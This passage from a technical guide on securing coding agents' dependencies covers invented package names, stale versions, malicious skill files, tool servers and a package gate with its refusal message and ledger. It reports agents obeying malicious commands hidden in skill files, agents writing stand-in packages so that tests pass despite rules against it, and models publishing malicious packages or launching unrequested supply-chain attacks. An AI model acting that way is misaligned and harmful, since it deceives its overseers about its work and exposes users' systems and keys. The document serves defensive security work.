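The argument about pace is weaker than it looks, because most installs involve packages that the project already uses. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed. The agents imported a library in 29.5 per cent of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3 per cent. A person who approved only new dependencies would have about 13 decisions to make per thousand changes. (This leaves out transitive dependencies, and packages that an agent installs to try something and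 never adds to the project.)

### Packages that don't exist

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the standard early measurement of how often language models invent package names, in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2 per cent of the packages from commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those from open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

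An attacker who registers a package name that a model invented doesn't have to wait long for a model to recommend it again. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that about 45 per cent of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt. People call this attack slopsquatting, a name Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

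Those models are long out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, so the best models have hardly improved since 2024. DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. Smaller open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7 per cent of their Python packages on average. Letting them retrieve reference material before answering cut this to 11.5 per cent.

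All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. One malicious package could therefore reach users of four companies' models.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which allowed him to test whether attackers use such lists. During that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented, or about 1 per cent, and they registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. The test could have detected only a large effect, a rise from 1 per cent to about 10, but the results suggest that slopsquatting is still rare. Old malware may be as much of a concern, since the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had once found and removed malicious packages.

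The models in Churilov's study answered from memory, whereas an agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error and can look for the right one. That error protects the user only until somebody registers the name, so checking that a package exists is not enough, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. A list of approved names works better because it blocks both invented and mistyped names.

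### Old versions and the newest version

Agents also choose which version of a package to install. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents on 60 programming tasks, three times each, without telling them which packages to use. It counted a choice as stale if it ruled out the newest release. Claude Opus 5.5 made a stale choice in 29 per cent of the runs that involved the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39 per cent.

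On PyPI and npm, the agents mostly used install commands that look up the newest release, and none of their choices were stale. For GitHub workflows, they wrote versions from memory, and every run included a stale version. A typical line was `actions/checkout@v4`, when the current version was 7.0.1. That line is also risky because `v4` is a movable tag, like the ones the Trivy attackers redirected.

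*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compares dependency changes by agents and by people. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5 per cent of cases and people in 1.6 per cent. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, because 36.8 per cent needed an upgrade to a new major version, which often breaks existing code, compared with 12.9 per cent of the people's.

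Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a hook, which is a small program that runs automatically before the agent's action takes effect and can block it. YUL looks up each package in its registry, blocks nonexistent packages and stale versions, and gives the agent the version to use. With YUL installed, 39 of Opus's 42 stale runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54 ended on the newest release. For GitHub workflows, YUL suggests a full commit hash instead of a tag.

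Sharma and colleagues' rule of always requiring the newest release is the opposite of a cooldown, which they criticise for keeping projects on old versions longer. If an agent had specified litellm 1.82.6, which was clean, on 24 March 2026, a hook with this rule would have blocked it and recommended the malicious 1.82.8. A team can avoid this by having the hook look up the newest version on the team's own mirror, where the cooldown applies.

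### Which bad installs do agents catch?

Whether agents can be trusted to judge packages depends mainly on what they catch before installing. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up projects whose files pointed to a bad package. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to the files and the terminal. The table adds up their results for six of the attacks, counting an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything.

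| What was wrong | Caught, all nine combinations | Caught, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 30 of 30 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 30 of 30 |
| Unknown registry on the public internet | 30 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Extra registry listed inside the requirements file | 25 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 |
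| Package suggested only by an error message | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |

The right-hand column is the best evidence for letting agents decide. In one test, Opus downloaded and unpacked the package without installing it, which few people would have bothered to do. It found code that collected secrets and refused to continue.

But the same model's results varied with the harness. On an identical project, Opus caught a registry running on the local machine in all 10 Claude Code runs but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the unknown registry on the internet in every Copilot run and in no Claude Code run, so neither harness was safer in every case. A team that relied on an agent's judgement would therefore have to retest it after each change of model or harness.

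Agents also tend to warn too late. They installed a package under a wrong name 91 times, and in 68 of those cases they flagged the problem afterwards, when the package's code could already have run. When the installed version was vulnerable, Opus in Claude Code named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs, always after installing. A late warning does less harm in this case, because a vulnerability usually causes no damage until somebody exploits it.

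Instructions to an agent help only with the problem they cover. Telling agents to examine package sources led them to catch most hidden registries but no vulnerable versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions, it refused the vulnerable package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

They also wrote a hook of about 400 lines that checks the name, source and version of each package before pip runs. It caught ten of the eleven attacks it was meant for, missing only the package suggested by an error message, which every agent had caught. This score overstates how well the hook works, because they tested it on the attacks they had designed it for. Still, the result supports using both the hook and an agent, with the hook deciding and the agent free to object, since a wrong objection delays the team by only a few minutes but a wrong approval could expose every key on the machine.

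Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people, who may well miss an unfamiliar registry too. A fixed rule is therefore a better way to control sources and versions than a person who has to approve each command.

### Tool servers and skills

Agents also take in things that aren't packages in the usual sense, such as the mostly unused tool server at FutureSearch. Under the Model Context Protocol, such a server sends the agent a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. The harness passes this list to the model, which uses the descriptions to decide when to call a tool.

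A skill is a folder of files that an agent uses to learn how to do a particular job. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, describe the usual layout as a file of written instructions called `SKILL.md` and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Developers get skills from public marketplaces, copied repositories and colleagues, and rarely review them as they would review code.

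A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the skill's text as one long text. Harnesses label the parts, but nothing forces the model to treat a stranger's sentence as information rather than an instruction. If a skill for formatting reports describes some command as a routine first step, the agent may run that command with all the permissions of the developer who started the agent.

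Yang and colleagues measured how often agents follow malicious commands hidden in skill files. They generated 2,826 such files and gave them to two agents in 5,629 runs. Google's Gemini CLI went along with the hidden command in about 96 per cent of its runs and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 per cent. The figure for Qwen Code is less certain, because the three language models that judged the runs agreed on it no better than chance. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99 per cent of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command. Other agents may do better, but a team can't assume so without testing them.

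Malicious skills exist, though estimates of how many vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. They also cite Snyk's research on the registry ClawHub, where 13.4 per cent of skills had critical security flaws and a campaign known as ClawHavoc was distributing malware. The two figures measure different things, since a skill can have a critical flaw without being malicious.

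*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) finds that scanners often treat ordinary features as signs of malice, such as code they couldn't read or a command that installs software. One scanner flagged the official installation command of SDKMAN, a tool for managing Java versions, because somebody might one day compromise the download site. Such a flag is a reason to read the skill, which is often short enough for a person to read in full.

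### Approving a hash instead of a name

A tool can change after somebody has approved it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the service Postmark, had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Postmark hadn't published the package. Earlier versions had worked as expected, and a single added line of code did the copying. A user who had tested an early version and approved the tool by name would have received the malicious version with the next update.

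An approval should therefore apply to one hash. For a packaged tool server, the team can use a lock file, as for any package. The team also shouldn't start the server with a launcher that fetches the newest version each time, which is how Cursor started one at FutureSearch.

For a skill, the hash has to cover the whole folder, because somebody could change a script and leave `SKILL.md` as it was. The method is the same as for a dataset with several files:

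```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path

def skill_hash(folder):
    root = Path(folder)
    total = hashlib.sha256()
    for path in sorted(p for p in root.rglob("*") if p.is_file()):
        name = path.relative_to(root).as_posix()
        digest = hashlib.sha256(path.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
        total.update(f"{digest} {name!r}\n".encode("utf-8"))
    return total.hexdigest()
```

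The gate should reject folders that contain symbolic links, since a link can point to files that this script doesn't read. The agent should then load the skill from a read-only copy, so that nobody can change it between the check and its use.

If a tool server runs on somebody else's computer, the team has no files to hash. It can hash the list of tools and their descriptions and block the server when either changes. This would expose a new instruction hidden in a description, but not a change like the one in postmark-mcp, where the tool could do something extra while its description stayed the same. A skill that tells the agent to follow the instructions on a web page has the same weakness, because the page's owner can rewrite them. In both cases the team can only limit what the agent hands over.

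### A gate that the agent can't change

The agent should run in a container that can reach only the team's mirror and a short list of other addresses. A setting in pip's configuration isn't enough, because the agent can override it by adding `--index-url` to a command. Bagmar and Saraf's hook checks `pip install` commands but misses installs through `uv sync`. A network restriction covers every installer. It would also have blocked the unknown registries that most agents accepted, whether or not the agent noticed anything odd.

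The agent's environment should contain no credentials for publishing packages. If the agent has to propose changes on GitHub, its token should allow only that, and only in one repository. The October attack on LiteLLM was possible because the company's agents had an owner's token. Agents can also be the source of an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI and that the package had run on 15 systems. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs.

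Most requests don't need a human reviewer. If the mirror already has the package, the agent gets it immediately. If it doesn't, a script can run the first checks and send plausible requests to a reviewer. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests checking a package's existence, age, origin and reputation before an agent installs it, and calls this a research gap. Existence and age are easy to look up, and an attestation can help with origin. Reputation is harder to judge because an attacker can write convincing documentation for a package that nobody uses.

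The gate, not the agent, writes a ledger entry for each request, including those it refuses. A series of refused names may be the first sign that a skill or project file is misleading the agent.

### One refused install

Suppose our researcher asks an agent to add a second scorer to her false-belief evaluation. The agent runs `pip install false-belief-scorer` (a made-up name). The mirror doesn't have the package, so pip reports an error.

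An agent's response to a missing package depends on how the team has set it up. For *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. In one set of 16 runs, the agent wrote a stand-in for the package every time, and the tests passed. When Matter added a prompt rule forbidding stand-ins, the agent still wrote one in 15 of 24 runs. In the researcher's case, a stand-in might be a scorer that marks every answer correct.

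Matter got much better results from a simple agent that had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Two models completed 16 runs under these conditions without writing any stand-ins. With so few runs, the true rate of stand-ins could still be as high as 17 per cent. Matter also had to make further changes before this approach worked with two existing agents.

The researcher's agent therefore has a tool for requesting packages. It calls the tool and gives its reason. The gate's script finds that somebody published false-belief-scorer on PyPI nine days ago, with no attestation and no link to any source code. It replies:

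```
Package gate (run by your team): REFUSED false-belief-scorer
Reason: first published 9 days ago; no source repository
Already approved: inspect-ai
Do not write a replacement for this package.
If nothing approved will do, call report_blocked and stop.
```

Advice to an agent has to identify its source in the first line. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's reasoning described YUL's advice as a possible prompt injection (text planted to mislead a model) in 9 of 30 GitHub workflow runs. DeepSeek's harness had passed on the advice as an ordinary error message without naming YUL. Opus did not suspect an injection, because Claude Code labels messages from hooks and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user.

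The gate then adds this entry to the ledger:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Coding agent on eval-02, for the task "add a second scorer" |
| Artefact | PyPI, false-belief-scorer, newest version |
| Evidence seen | Published 9 days ago; no attestation; no source repository; nobody read the code |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Decided by | Standing rule on new packages, approved by J. Abel |

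The agent can now use one of Inspect's scorers or stop. In case it writes a stand-in anyway, the gate runs the earlier import check on the agent's changes. The check reports `false_belief_scorer` even if the agent has created a file with that name, because the name isn't on the list of allowed modules. That list has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.
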